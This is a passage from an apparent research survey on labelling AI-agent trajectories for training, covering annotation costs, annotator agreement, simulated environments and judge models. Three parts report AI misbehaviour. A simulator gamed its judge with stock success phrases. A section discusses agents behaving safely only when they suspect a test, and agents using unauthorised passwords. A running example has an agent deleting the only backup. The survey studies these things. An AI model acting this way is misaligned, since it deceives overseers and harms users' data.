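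Most of these logs were short, with 126 of the 184 having at most ten entries. The researchers ran their most elaborate system on only 30 questions from one test set because its long logs were hard to annotate. Even with a short log, if the agent had searched the web, the annotator had to visit the same sites to find out whether the agent had missed the information or it was never there.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest evidence on long trajectories. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the decisive error in failed trajectories from coding, web and planning tasks. The final dataset has 1,140 trajectories with an average of 156 steps, seven times the average in Who&When, yet a student typically spent only 30 to 40 minutes on each.

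The difference is small partly because the 27.5 minutes include discussion and cross-checking, and partly because the students probably didn't read every word. Travel-planning tasks supplied 685 of the trajectories, and a mid-length log in that group has between 130,000 and 186,000 characters. Reading it in full at 250 words a minute would take an hour and a half to two hours. To help them, the students had summaries written by a language model, which described what the agents did but not where the error began.

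Labelling a sequence as a success or failure takes less time. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students independently judged each of 1,128 trajectories in which agents operated computers and phones for up to 100 steps. Senior researchers settled disagreements. This took about 800 hours in total, or 43 minutes per trajectory, so each student spent at most about 14 minutes per trajectory on average.

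Labelling only the outcome of a sequence is quicker partly because it leaves out what happened along the way. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that answered a quiz question correctly after eight wasted rounds of searching. In a final check on whether the man they had found was an actor, one agent reasoned that he was a software engineer and then answered yes. An outcome label would record the whole sequence as a success.

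These times help show whether step labels save money as well as trajectories. By Ren and Xie's result, they do if labelling all $H$ steps of a trajectory takes less than $H$ times as long as giving one verdict. Finding the decisive error in a long log took the students two or three times as long as a verdict, far less than 100 times. Much of the work is reading the log, and someone who has read it can probably label the other steps in little extra time. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different tasks and readers, and step labels save money only if they are correct.

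### Making demonstrations from scratch

Recording new behaviour takes far more work than judging existing behaviour. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators from the data vendor Turing invented computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying them out. The protocol forbade them to use AI. Turing reported that each trajectory took 4 hours to produce and another 3.15 hours to review, for a total of 7.15 hours. The 850 recordings last 166 hours in total, or about 12 minutes each, so most of the four hours went on other work, including designing the task.

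The original estimate for the job was 1,960 hours, but the final figure was 6,077.5 because calibrating the work added further rounds of review. The people making the recordings had written the tasks themselves and were trying to do them properly. Even so, reviewers could not resolve doubts about 327 of the 850 demonstrations, and the researchers left these out as positive examples. Dividing all the hours by the remaining 523 gives 11.6 hours per confirmed demonstration.

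The same hours of work also produced labelled failures. The annotators wrote their tasks in pairs that differed in one requirement, such as whether a logo should contain a triangle or a pentagon. Attaching each recording to the other task's instruction gives a trajectory that looks competent but does the wrong thing. Reviewing these swapped pairs took 15 minutes each and confirmed all 850 as failures. In some of them, the person reached the goal in the swapped instruction but also took an action it didn't include, such as posting to a company-wide channel. This is similar to the fault in the disk-space example.

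These negative examples take little work to produce, but they come from recordings of people who made no mistakes, so they provide little evidence of how a given model fails. Lù and colleagues acknowledge that the set lacks the loops, crashes and gradual drift found in real failures.

### Why agreement depends on the question

LongRCA Bench includes 294 trajectories that more than one student labelled, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%.

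The students agreed more often than they would have by guessing, since two people picking steps at random from a 156-step log would agree less than 1% of the time. When they disagreed, their choices were within five steps of each other in only 31 of 185 cases. Students who blamed the same member of the agent team chose the same step 59% of the time. When they blamed different members, their choices were typically 42 steps apart, so they seem to have had different explanations of the failure.

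One 223-step trajectory shows how this can happen. A team of agents was planning a trip on a budget of $1,200. At step 73, one of them began recording nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. Another agent checked the budget and approved it. A third corrected a different sum but left the lodging at $317. The lodging actually cost $634, which brought flights and lodging to $1,230, $30 over budget. The official label is step 73, because the misreading first appears there. But a reader might have picked step 74, because the property recorded at step 73 wasn't the one the agents chose, and the one they chose appears at step 74. A reader might also have blamed the agent that approved the budget, if the labelling rules had not excluded missed checks.

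Decisive errors are hard to identify. Zhang, Yin and colleagues define one as an error whose correction would have turned failure into success, provided that everything afterwards went right, so annotators have to imagine a run that never took place. The formal definition then selects the earliest such error, but the experts' written instructions were to blame whichever agent made the most serious mistake, which can lead to a different step. The instructions were also to "allow for some subjectivity".

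This affects how to interpret models' scores on the same task. The strongest existing method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested found the exact step in 13.2% of trajectories. Their own method picks out suspicious steps, then compares them with earlier instructions to see whether an agent made the error or inherited it. It reached 24.1% with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a subset of 200 trajectories, Kimi K3 scored highest of the five models using this method, at 31.5%.

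The models are clearly worse than the students, but by less than these low scores suggest, because the students don't come near 100% agreement with each other. On the trajectories with several human labels, pairs of students gave the same answer 40.3% of the time, while the new method matched a randomly chosen student's answer about 23.5% of the time.

Readers agree more often when there are fewer possible answers. In OSReward, all three students gave the same verdict on 75% of trajectories, and pairs of students agreed 83.3% of the time. With only two possible verdicts, though, two readers would agree about half the time by chance. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.797. The ordinary formula gives at most about 0.67 for a two-way verdict with this much agreement, so their figure is not directly comparable with kappas from other studies.

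Several things explain the kappa of 0.84 that Ning and colleagues obtained for single actions. Their three annotators judged one action at a time and did not have to search the whole trajectory for the step where the failure began. An experienced annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. This left about four labelled steps per trajectory, of which 44% were misaligned, many of them flagrantly. In one case, an agent had extracted the subtitles from a video as the user wanted, and the researchers then inserted a command that deleted the video. The remaining disagreements were mainly about how severe a harm was.

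Under the guidelines, annotators in doubt were also to prefer the label "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the user's objective. This makes labels more consistent, but also more lenient in the cases where a developer most needs guidance. For example, deleting an old archive supports the objective of freeing disk space. The guidelines separately require annotators to flag a loss of data that the user would not want, but deciding what the user would want is again ambiguous.

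Judging single actions can also miss omissions. In the disk-space case, the agent's failure to look for a second copy doesn't appear at any step.

A developer who already knows which fault to correct can ask a much narrower question, such as whether the agent deleted a file without first confirming that a copy existed. Most readers of the log could agree on the answer, and they could find the relevant steps quickly by searching for delete commands. Narrow questions like this only work for faults that somebody has already thought of.

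### When a model writes the first draft

Agreement between labellers can also be high because they start from the same draft labels. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 coding-agent trajectories with more than 63,000 steps in total. They considered purely manual labelling prohibitively expensive at this scale, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then reviewed each complete trajectory and decided on the final labels. On the failed trajectories, kappa between the two people ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label.

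These labels included the decisive error, on which the students in LongRCA Bench often disagreed. The material probably explains part of the difference. The failed trajectories here averaged 42 steps, and half of the decisive errors came by step 7, so the readers had less to search. The tasks were also all of one kind, and automatic tests showed what had gone wrong at the end.

The draft may account for some of the rest. People tend to stay close to a proposed answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose two reviewers each independently leave the drafted step unchanged in 80% of trajectories, whether or not it is correct. Both will keep the draft in 64% of trajectories, so they will agree at least that often, even if they would never have agreed without a draft.

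A high kappa between people who saw the same draft is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct. A better test would be to give some annotators no draft, or to plant errors in some of the drafts and count how many the annotators miss. The students in LongRCA Bench received a summary of events, which carries less of this risk because it doesn't contain a proposed answer. Readers could still be misled if the summary leaves out the step that matters.

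Huang and colleagues have built a labelling tool in which a model first proposes questions and answers them, and a person then edits the result. The tool records whether each answer came from the model or the person, so a developer can see how often people change the draft. A low rate of changes could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are not paying attention.

### A budget for 10,000 trajectories

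The published times allow a rough budget, but prices are harder to establish. Lù and colleagues give Turing's hours but not its rates, and the students who labelled LongRCA Bench took part as members of the research group. The last column of the table therefore assumes a flat $50 an hour for illustration. Specialists could cost several times as much.

| What the developer gets | Hours each | Hours for 10,000 | Cost at $50 an hour |
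|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error and reason, mostly in short logs, with cross-checking | 0.46 | 4,600 | $230,000 |
| Decisive error in logs of about 156 steps, one reader, no adjudication | 0.58 | 5,800 | $290,000 |
| Success or failure, three readers plus adjudication | 0.71 | 7,100 | $355,000 |
| New task with a recorded and reviewed human demonstration | 7.15 | 71,500 | $3.6 million |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the 4,600 hours in the top row are about two and a half years of work for one person, and the 71,500 hours in the bottom row are about 40 years. The 4,600 hours cover diagnosing failures that an agent has already produced. They don't include running the agent or supplying a better action for the step that went wrong. The 71,500 hours produce new tasks and new behaviour, but at the rejection rate in AgentHorizon, only about 6,200 of the 10,000 demonstrations would pass review.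 The developer would also get up to 10,000 swapped failures, but would need about 116,000 hours to get 10,000 confirmed demonstrations.

A large AI company could afford even the last of these sums, but having people search for rare faults would be unreasonably expensive. If an agent destroys something valuable in one attempt out of 10,000, collecting 1,000 natural examples would mean reviewing about ten million trajectories. At 27.5 minutes each, that would take 4.6 million hours, or more than 2,500 working years. Human labelling of rare faults is only practical if something else first narrows the search or makes the fault more common. For example, a program could look for delete commands, a judge model could select trajectories for review (though people would never see the faults it missed), or a simulated environment could stage the situation.

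A developer may also have to pay people to read and label more sequences if the corrected agent shows new faults. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies went on and on. The early labels did not cover what the agent had since learned to do.

### What more money doesn't buy

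Extra hours help little if the readers don't know the subject. The students who judged OSReward trajectories first spent time using the applications themselves, and they had to write down a reason for every verdict, but they still disagreed on a quarter of the trajectories. Practice seems to help. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of students chose the same step 24.7% of the time in the trial round and 40.3% in the main round, although the two rounds used different trajectories. But the recordings in AgentHorizon involve 112 desktop applications, and nobody is an expert in all of them. To judge the deletion at step 12, a reader needs to know how one company makes its backups. Perhaps three people know that, and labelling would take them away from their other work.

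Even an expert can't see what the record leaves out. In the travel-planning example, the search results listed a price without saying whether it was for one night or the whole stay, and a reader could only tell from the rules of the test. Hiring more people to read the same log would not have supplied that fact, and might have produced a confident majority for the wrong answer. The recordings in AgentHorizon have a similar gap, since they contain screenshots and actions but not the full state of the applications. For some faults, the money would be better spent on saving a copy of the machine before and after each attempt.

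Some trajectories have no single correct label. For example, a demonstration may show only one of several sensible ways to free disk space, and a labeller who marks every departure from it as bad will teach the agent to avoid good actions. Researchers usually remove doubtful cases. Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded 60 of 1,200 trajectories because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. This is reasonable for a test set, which needs clear answers, but an agent trained only on clear cases gets no examples of borderline ones, where it is hard to say what the user has permitted. They mention one alternative, a dataset called MP-Bench, which records disagreement by allowing several plausible failure steps in the same trajectory.

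Finally, the harm may appear long after the action. In the failed coding trajectories that Zhao and colleagues studied, half contained their decisive error by step 7, but it took until around step 16 for half to show visible signs of trouble. In LongRCA Bench, 28.4% of trajectories went on for more than 100 steps after the decisive error. Someone with the complete record can, with time, trace the harm back to the error, but not if the harm comes after the record ends. Deleting the backup does no visible damage until the database fails, perhaps months after the 40-step clean-up, and by then the trajectory may already be in the training data, labelled as a success.

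## Simulated environments and model-written action sequences

On a simulated server, a developer can make the database fail a minute after the agent reports success, then use a program to check whether anything remains to restore. On a real server, it might take months to learn whether a deleted backup mattered. The developer can also run the same dangerous clean-up thousands of times in simulation.

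There are three ways to produce such trajectories. The agent can use real software in a sandbox, an isolated machine where its mistakes do no outside damage. A language model can simulate the tools, making up each reply the agent receives. Or a language model can write the entire trajectory, including the agent's actions.

### Real software in a sandbox

People used to build sandboxed environments by hand, so collections were small. τ²-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, has three. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 build 1,000. Starting from 100 popular website names, it generated applications such as shops and travel services. For each application it wrote ten user tasks, designed a database to support them, filled it with sample records, and coded the tools an agent uses to read and change those records. It also wrote a check for each task that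 compares the database before and after the attempt. The pipeline ran the code as it went and returned any errors to GPT-5 for another try. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

Model fees were about $57 per 100 environments, or 57 cents for an application with ten tasks. By comparison, a single human demonstration in AgentHorizon took more than seven hours of paid work. However, an environment provides tasks to practise on and no examples of good behaviour, so the agent still has to attempt the tasks. Wang and colleagues launched 1,024 attempts at each training step, and grading them with GPT-5 cost about $1.80 per step. Grading for a full run of 96 steps cost around $170, on top of the computing power to run and train the agent.

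Two judge models checked 100 of the environments and flagged bugs in 74% and 83% of them. They also flagged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks as blocked, meaning an agent would get a bad score whatever it did. During training, the environments caused errors in only about 4% of cases.

A hazard becomes common in a sandbox only if the developer builds it in. For *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) designed 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated sandbox, with files of varying sensitivity and known opportunities to go wrong. Claude Sonnet attempted most of the tasks nine or ten times, producing 357 trajectories with 2,947 steps in total. Of the 357 trajectories, 186 (52%) counted as violations. At that rate, collecting 1,000 bad examples takes about 1,900 attempts, compared with ten million for a fault that occurs naturally once in 10,000 attempts.

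The number of violations overstates how much a developer could learn from them. Most steps were labelled by rules based on which tool the agent used and how sensitive its files were, not on what it wrote. An agent that removed the customers' details before emailing a summary could therefore get the same label as one that sent the raw records, and a model trained on such labels might learn never to send email after opening a sensitive file. All 100 trajectories from research and communication tasks counted as violations, but only 4 of 90 did in system administration, the category closest to the disk-space task. Dhodapkar and Pishori used the data to build a statistical monitor that predicts trouble a few steps ahead. Rough labels may be enough for that, but correcting an agent requires finer ones.

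Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, took requests that were already harmful or contaminated from existing safety datasets, including AgentAlign. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these as multi-step tasks, which agents carried out in tool environments. The kind of task and the tools the agent called determined the label: proceed with a benign plan, refuse a harmful request, or revise a plan that had absorbed an attacker's instructions. GPT-5.4 then wrote a safety analysis of each trajectory and gave its own verdict, and the researchers discarded every analysis whose verdict contradicted the label.

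This yielded a training set built from 5,288 trajectories, which was used to train a guard model that comments on an agent's plans before it acts. Across four agents, the guard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised completion of the legitimate tasks from 28.45% to 68.60%. The filter catches analyses that disagree with the label, but it can't catch a wrong label, and it probably removes more of the borderline cases than the clear ones. The collection also provides little evidence about the deletion at step 12, because its bad trajectories begin with a malicious instruction, whereas the disk-space request was legitimate.

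### How many environments?

Developers have been increasing these numbers quickly. *EnvSched* (2026) lists EnvFactory, with 85 environments and 953 tasks, and EnvScaler, with 191 environments and about 7,000 task scenarios. *MintAct* (2026) used around 16,300 tasks in 3,348 mobile and desktop environments, which a coding agent kept revising until the tasks were solvable. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 created thousands.

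Variety in the environments seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues trained a small agent on only 10 of their environments, it became much worse on outside tests. It improved substantially with 100 and improved further with 526. These results concern general skill with tools, and a narrow correction may need fewer environments. Still, they suggest that it would be risky to stage the same server and archive 10,000 times.

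More environments don't necessarily provide more safety training. In *Agent World Model*, an attempt earns 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and −1 for a malformed tool call. The scoring penalises damage along the way only if the task's own check covers it. The collection leaves out tasks that an agent should refuse and assumes that the user has already logged in, so it avoids most questions of permission. After training, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score for avoiding hallucination (making things up, for example by calling a tool when none is suitable) fell from 76.42 to 70.80. The researchers suspect that the scoring caused this drop because it always encourages tool use. The two other agents they trained barely changed on this measure.

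### A language model that plays the tools

ToolEmu, an early system that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a language model in place of the software. The model read a description of a tool and the agent's call to it, then wrote what the tool would have returned. This let a developer test an agent on a bank account or a power grid without building the software for either. In one version, the model also had instructions to create situations where the agent was likely to cause harm.

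*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's open Qwen models, describes a model trained specifically to simulate environments, using more than ten million recorded interactions. The model's prompt explains the simulation task, lists the available actions, gives the machine's starting state and sometimes includes examples. A final instruction can control what happens in the simulation. In one published prompt, the machine has only 2 GB of free disk space, a large installation fails halfway through, and the disk then shows as full. Another sentence in the prompt could add an old archive with no second copy. The team used a small pool of real trajectories to generate about 4,000 simulated environments for everyday computer work.

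This takes little engineering but requires a model call for every step. The Qwen team value the control it gives them and the possibility of simulating systems that are unsafe to experiment on, and they say that saving money isn't the purpose.

Models that simulate environments are unreliable at predicting how an action changes the environment, which is where safety training most needs them to be reliable. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. Each model received the tool's code and a complete description of the current state, and had to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the state. The models left the state alone at least 99% of the time when a call should change nothing, but got the new state exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases when a call should change something.

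The agent often can't tell that anything is wrong. For four of the models, the reply matched the real tool's word for word in at least half of the failures on calls that required three or more changes. In other cases the reply was wrong too. When asked to mark a task as completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it already was, although the description it had been given said "in progress". Four models rejected three valid wildlife records for invented reasons, such as claiming that a valid latitude was impossible. An agent trained on wrong replies like these learns to avoid actions that work.

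Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes, the correct answer included a value that no model could have predicted, such as a timestamp. But when a tool should have created a new record, the failing models usually left it out, and they tended to neglect side effects in general. Harm from an agent is often a side effect, so a simulator with this weakness may not show an agent the consequences of deleting a backup. Letting the models reason first hardly helped most of them.

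Targeted training helped a little. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples, and it got the state right in 45.3% of all cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven. The mixture of examples mattered more than their number. A version trained only on calls that change something never gave the correct reply when a call failed or changed nothing. Even the model trained on the better mixture rarely handled five or more changes correctly. A developer who wants reliable consequences can keep the facts in an ordinary database and use the model only for the wording. The Qwen team did something similar for search tasks, basing each of 1,000 fictional worlds on a database with 300 to 500 rows.

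### Trajectories written from start to finish

The cheapest method has a model write the whole trajectory, without a software environment or an agent. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, began with a few recorded trajectories and used a model to discard any that were incomplete, illogical or badly formatted. They then gave GPT-5 or o4-mini one of the remaining examples, a list of tools and the rules of the setting, and asked for a new trajectory. A single call produced the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the tools' outputs. Finally, a program repaired broken formatting and removed trajectories that used unlisted tools.

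In this way, Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 customer-service trajectories into 90,000 and 76 office trajectories into 30,000, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 23.8% on two customer-service tests before training, 35.7% after training on the original 5,000 and 49.3% after training on the 90,000. When the training sets were the same size, the invented trajectories were about as useful as the recorded ones on two groups of tests and better on the third. A few thousand good records can therefore yield a much larger useful training set if a stronger model is available to elaborate on them.

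In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to generate examples of bad behaviour on demand. They sampled a set of tools and an environment, then had a model write a safe or unsafe trajectory to fit them. They filtered out trajectories that had inconsistent tool interactions, invalid action sequences or safety labels that the events didn't support, and those that closely resembled another example. They paired each remaining trajectory with a written policy that explained the judgement, since an action that is fine in a personal workspace may need approval on a shared system. The final set has more than 20,000 trajectories.

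Training on this set raised a safeguard model's average F1 score across six safety tests from 58.47 to 88.15, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 84.17. A safeguard model judges the behaviour of other agents, and its F1 score falls with both missed violations and false alarms. Scores ranged from 99.40 on one test to 62.79 on OpenAgentSafety. The model had scored 72.20 on OpenAgentSafety after supervised fine-tuning alone, but the reinforcement learning that followed lowered this score while raising the average, possibly because the safeguard was adapting to the way the model that wrote the sequences portrays unsafe behaviour.

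An agent trained on such trajectories would face the same risk. The model writes each sequence with the disastrous deletion already decided, so it may make the archive's importance obvious or make the agent implausibly careless. These data are off-policy, so the mistakes in them may not match those of a particular agent, which may be subtler. None of the filters runs the commands, either. Li and colleagues concede that their data can be no more correct than the model that wrote them.

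### Training in simulation and testing elsewhere

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, ran the most direct comparison of simulated and real practice. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to simulate an online shop, a set of household tasks and a group of realistic websites. The model learned from recorded steps, each with a written explanation of why the action led to that result. They then trained agents in the simulations by reinforcement learning and tested them in the original environments.

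The table shows their results for one of three agents and one of two training methods (GRPO). It also includes Li and colleagues' office experiment, in which o4-mini simulated the applications, and the search experiment from *Qwen-AgentWorld*. "Real" means the original test environment or a live search engine. Figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for WideSearch, which scores the items in a table that the agent compiles from the web.

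| Test | Practice in simulation only | Practice in the real environment only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shop) | 63.9 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 66.3 | 70.9 | 75.9 |
| WebArena (websites) | 9.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| OfficeBench, two applications | 64.7 | 60.8 | not tested |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 34.5 | 28.6 | not tested |
| WideSearch | 50.3 | 45.6 | not tested |

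Chen and colleagues made 12 comparisons between simulated and real practice, covering all their agents and methods on the shop and household tests. Agents that had practised only in simulation scored on average 1.7 points lower on the shop and 5.6 points lower on the household tasks than agents that had taken 80,000 steps, or roughly 8,000 trajectories, in the original environment. After just 5,000 real steps, the simulation-trained agents overtook the others in nine of the 12 comparisons and were never more than 1.2 points behind. This is strong evidence that a little real practice after simulation can replace a much larger amount of real practice, although the simulator also needed real records to learn from. With 10,000 recorded steps, it was already good enough for agents to exceed 50% on the shop.

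The websites are hard to reset and rarely give a useful score, so practising on them helped agents little, and no agent completed more than 15% of the tasks with any method.

The quality of the simulator also matters. Wang and colleagues compared their coded applications with a version in which GPT-5 simulated the same tools. The coded version produced the better agent in all nine comparisons, which paired three agents with three tests. On τ²-bench, practice with GPT-5 lowered the largest agent's score from 36.69% to 31.39%, while practice with the coded version raised it to 39.03%. The Qwen team trained an agent on everyday computer work with their specialised simulator, and its score on one test rose from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the agent scored 47.8.

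All these tests reward finishing the task, so they show that competence carries over from simulation, but not whether restraint does. An agent might learn to use tools in a simulated office and still not learn to leave other people's files alone in a real one. Restraint may carry over less well because it depends on who owns what and what each action would cause, details that simulators tend to get wrong.

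Automatic methods for choosing tasks can also miss rare faults. Chen and colleagues generated new tasks from those on which an agent's results varied most. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of a pass-or-fail score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a task the agent completes half the time, but about 0.0001 for one it fails once in 10,000 attempts. The system would treat the second task as mastered, so a developer has to specifically request tasks that include the hazard.

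### Agents that learn the simulator

The main objection to these methods is that an agent learns to succeed in the simulator, which may differ from the real environment. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the possible differences into what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds and how the agent is scored.

In the search experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent learned behaviour suited to its simulator. The simulated search engine was instructed to "tease information without fully answering" in its result snippets, so the agent had to open pages for the details. During training, it went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4.0. An agent trained on a live search engine found that the snippets were often sufficient and went down to 1.5. The agent trained in simulation did better on a test that rewards thoroughness, but it had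 wrongly learned that search engines withhold full answers from their snippets.

A developer can exploit this effect. If old archives in a simulation are often the only copy, an agent should learn to check for others. But it may also learn things that nobody intended. In the office experiment of Li and colleagues, the real calendar returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulated one explained that the meeting overlapped with lunch. The extra help made the simulation better for training, and the agent did well in the real application. With deletion, such help could be dangerous. A simulated server might return a message saying that an archive looks important, and the agent might come to rely on a warning that no real delete command gives.

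Agents can exploit the scoring too. When the Qwen team trained their simulator, a judge model scored the simulator's predictions of what a tool would return. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without improving its predictions. The team then restricted what the judge could see and based a tenth of the score on checks by a program. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, o4-mini both simulated the environment and decided whether the agent had succeeded. If it loses track of an agent's mistake, such as deleting a backup, it may also fail to lower the agent's score. Programmed checks avoid this problem but can be too rigid. Wang and colleagues got their best agents by giving a judge model the output of a program as evidence, though this approach still depends on the judge.

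One response is to vary the simulation so much that an agent can't benefit from its quirks, as roboticists do when they train robots under random lighting and friction. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this to tools, with noisy requests, ambiguous tool names, misleading descriptions and unreliable results. Such variation should help with the kinds of disturbance the developer varies, but it won't add hazards the developer never thought of.

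Another response is to copy more of the real environment into the simulation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that clone existing websites or build on real medical records, though it notes that such methods generally simplify what they copy. For the disk-space task, the best simulation may be a restored copy of a company's own server, with its untidy folders and unexplained archives. The agent could practise its last few thousand steps on the real server, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, but only with actions that someone can undo, which rules out deleting the only backup.

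### When the agent suspects a test

A capable agent may notice that its environment is simulated and behave better because of it. For example, if one version of a model uses passwords nobody gave it in 40% of sandbox scenarios and the next version does so in only 3%, some or all of the drop may come from the newer version recognizing the sandbox more often.

The improvement could be entirely genuine, but the new version might instead misbehave only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, an overall rate of 3% would mean a rate of 30% in the rest, not far below the old version's 40%. If it suspected a test in half of the scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 6%, still a large improvement. We can't tell from the overall rate alone which of these is true.

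Comparing scenarios in which the model's output mentions a possible test with those in which it doesn't would help, but wouldn't be conclusive. A model may suspect a test without any sign of this in its output, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion are likely to differ in other ways, such as a more blatant temptation. A better experiment would keep the hazard the same and vary only the signs of staging, for instance placeholder names, unusually tidy folders or a password file in plain view.

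Training can make the problem worse. If every dangerous archive in the training data sits on an obviously artificial server, the agent can get a perfect score by being careful only on artificial servers. Developers can weaken that association by using the same artificial server for harmless cases, including some where a second copy exists and deleting the archive is correct. They can also put dangerous archives in restored copies of working machines. The agent then has to check the backups to know what to do, because it can no longer tell from the style of the server.

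## How reliable automatic labels are

Simulated servers produce trajectories much faster than people can read them. The graduate students who labelled OSReward each spent up to 14 minutes judging whether a trajectory had succeeded. At that rate, one reader would need about 2,300 hours to label 10,000 trajectories, and the training run in *Agent World Model* used that many in ten updates. Programs and models therefore do most of the labelling, and an agent trained on their labels can learn their mistakes.

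### Four checks on the deleted backup

The simplest automatic label comes from a program that inspects the final state of the machine. On the disk-space task, a program that measures free space would pass the trajectory that deleted the only backup. If the program also tried to restore the database from a backup, it would fail that trajectory, but it wouldn't show which step caused the failure. Such programs also make mistakes about what they do check. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of built-in checks for phone tasks with human verdicts. When the checks passed an attempt, they were right 98.6% of the time, but they failed 12.8% of the attempts that people considered successful.

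A program can also compare every step with a list of forbidden events, such as deleting anything in a backup folder. This would identify step 12 as the bad step. But it would also wrongly flag an agent that deletes an archive after confirming that a second copy exists, and it would miss one that moves the archive to a temporary folder and empties that folder ten steps later. To label both cases correctly, the program has to check whether another copy exists at that moment, which requires access to the machine as well as the text of the command.

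In replay, the developer restores the machine to an earlier step, changes what the agent does there and lets it continue. If changing step 12 turns a failure into a success and changing step 20 doesn't, step 12 is to blame. But replay works only if the original attempt was marked as a failure, and a final check that measures only free space would mark it as a success. In fault injection, the developer starts from a clean-up that went well and inserts the deletion at step 12, so they already know how to label that step.

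A judge model reads the transcript and gives a verdict. It needs no rule about backups, so of the four methods it is the most likely to catch a harm that nobody anticipated. It might notice that the agent never looked for a second copy, but it would need access to the machine to check whether one existed. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang let judge models run code and tests to decide whether a coding attempt failed because of the agent or the task. The best judge's agreement with the human labels reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people.

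### Tasks built with their answers

A program that generates a task can also generate the correct answer to every part of it. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with escape rooms for teams of agents. In each puzzle, the agents pick out the real clue from decoys, solve the mathematics or code in it, read an instrument, call a tool and apply the result. Some puzzles depend on others, so the agents also have to choose a workable order. Because the program has the right output for every action, it can mark each one without a human or a judge model.

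Five language models, most of them run at three randomness settings, attempted 200 rooms with and without tools, producing 5,200 labelled traces. Running the agents costs money, but labelling another trace costs almost nothing. For another collection, TRAIL, Ma and colleagues estimate human labelling at about $38 per trace, based on five people spending a total of 115 minutes on each trace at $20 an hour.

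For four of the five models, between 7.7% and 12.2% of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 30.4%. A label for the whole puzzle would count all these actions as part of a success. Choosing the wrong puzzle to work on next never made that puzzle fail, while an error in the final update always did. Some of the errors hidden by a puzzle-level label may still have hurt the team later in the room, so the share of hidden errors depends on how much of the task each label covers.

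An escape room contains nobody else's property, so a wrong action there is mistaken but not unauthorised. The same method could cover permission if the generator set whether each archive on a simulated server has a second copy and whether the user has allowed its deletion. It could then label step 12 correctly in any number of variants, though someone would still have to write the rules for what counts as allowed.

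Ma and colleagues also argue that labelled traces go out of date when the underlying model changes. In their rooms, GPT-5.4 got more actions right overall than the older GPT-4.1 (82.2% against 78.3%), but it chose the right puzzle less often (65.6% against 70.9%). DeepSeek-R1 always chose the right puzzle but identified the right clue only 46.2% of the time, while the other four models did so at least 97% of the time. The labels stay correct when the model changes, since deleting the only backup is wrong whichever model does it, but examples of one model's mistakes may include errors that another model doesn't make and omit errors that it does.

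Detectors of bad steps have the same problem. One judge model's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) differed by nearly 0.38 between the best and worst sources of traces. Detectors trained on many labelled examples varied much less. These comparisons are between models tested at the same time, so they don't show how fast a given collection becomes less useful. They are still a reason to prefer labelling methods that a developer can rerun, because a program can relabel a new model's attempts overnight, whereas human readers would have to start again.

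### Judge models compared with people

Judge models do about as well as people at deciding whether a phone agent has done what it was asked. Wang and colleagues collected 931 trajectories and had two to four graduate students label each one. The students agreed 88.4% of the time and discussed the cases where they disagreed. Across six judging methods and five language models, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The highest score came from a simple prompt with 48 screenshots spread over the attempt.

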